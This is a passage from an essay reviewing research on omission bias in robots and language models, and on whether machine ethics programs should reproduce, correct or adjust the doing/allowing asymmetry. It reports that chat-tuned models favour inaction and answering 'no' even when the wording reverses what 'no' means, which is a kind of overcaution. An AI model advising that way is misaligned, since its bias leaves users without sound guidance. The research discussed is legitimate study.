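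*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) adds some support for the effect on blame. It reports similar patterns in Japan and the United States, with greater blame for robots that failed to intervene.

However, people don't always want robots to save the larger number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, using rescue dilemmas in which the alternative wasn't doing nothing. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. In the mine case, people may therefore be objecting partly to the robot's inaction.

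### Omission bias in language models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the moral advice of language models with people's answers. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. A second study, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, found both biases again, and so did a third that used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

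In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without this tuning did not, and neither did one tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that tuning a model as a chatbot can introduce a preference for inaction, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

*OMIT the Action* tested more models on its mirrored pairs. The share of pairs where a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. The rate was lower for larger models within each of three families. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. These rates overstate how common the bias is in moral dilemmas generally, because the researchers selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Across eight models, the average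 was about 30% on the selected scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

The benchmark also confounds omission bias with a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions of every scenario. Some models have this preference. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that replacing neutral A/B options with yes/no in English increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

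*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in 1.35 million trials with ten newer models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference between the words, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed, regardless of which label meant agreement. In *OMIT the Action*, agreeing always means acting, so this tendency would look like action bias.

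A better test would also include questions where "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" Researchers could also let the model answer in its own words. When Huang did this and had other models classify the answers, two families of classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time.

These biases could also affect formal models if a language model helps to write the options or the ethical rules. Asking the language model to check its own answers may not help. In *OMIT the Action*, telling models to imagine the same situation with the default reversed increased omission bias on average, as did asking them to argue against their first answer. Having them state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias, but also led them to choose action in both versions more often.

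### Reproducing, correcting or adjusting the asymmetry

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord support reproducing human judgments because they expect people to want autonomous systems that settle dilemmas in human-like ways and can justify the result. They cite a large study by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which participants' choices fitted double effect regardless of their backgrounds. People would probably find such a system easier to understand and predict.

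It is hard to decide which human judgments a program should copy. If it followed the standard people apply to other people, it would sometimes do nothing in cases where participants in the first mine experiment blamed a robot for not acting. Under the standard for robots, its verdicts might have to depend on whether the robot had a mechanical or humanoid body, which is absurd as a moral principle. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect different decisions from robots than from humans, and that this calls into question whether to build existing moral theories into robots.

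The case for correcting the asymmetry is strongest when the asymmetry depends on wording, because no theory of doing and allowing harm can justify a model changing its advice just because the question has a different label. Woollard's argument that an empty car has no body of its own to protect also gives a reason to allow machines less freedom to allow harm.

An asymmetry that psychologists call a bias isn't necessarily an error. In the example of the injured deer, someone could refuse to order the killing and also refuse to overrule a friend who had decided on it. *OMIT the Action* counts this as omission bias but states that the measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. Correcting for omission bias can also go too far. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias among the eight main models, but it chose to act in both versions of 23% of the pairs,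 the highest rate of action bias.

A third approach is to make the asymmetry adjustable, for example by letting the user set how many lives an agent must save for each person it kills. This fits HERA's design, which includes several moral principles partly so that a robot can signal uncertainty when they disagree. The program could also report the number at which its verdict changes. Throwing the switch to save five people and kill one is permissible if the required number is five or less. With five people on each track, it is permissible only if the number is one or less. A user who rejects the modeller's number can then still use the result.

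An operator could rig the verdict by choosing the number after seeing the case. An adjustable number therefore works best in a program that advises people and shows them how the verdict changes with the number. A driverless car has to act before anyone could review the verdict, so somebody has to set its number in advance. Regulators can use surveys to learn which choices the public would find shocking, but they would still need a moral argument for the number they chose.
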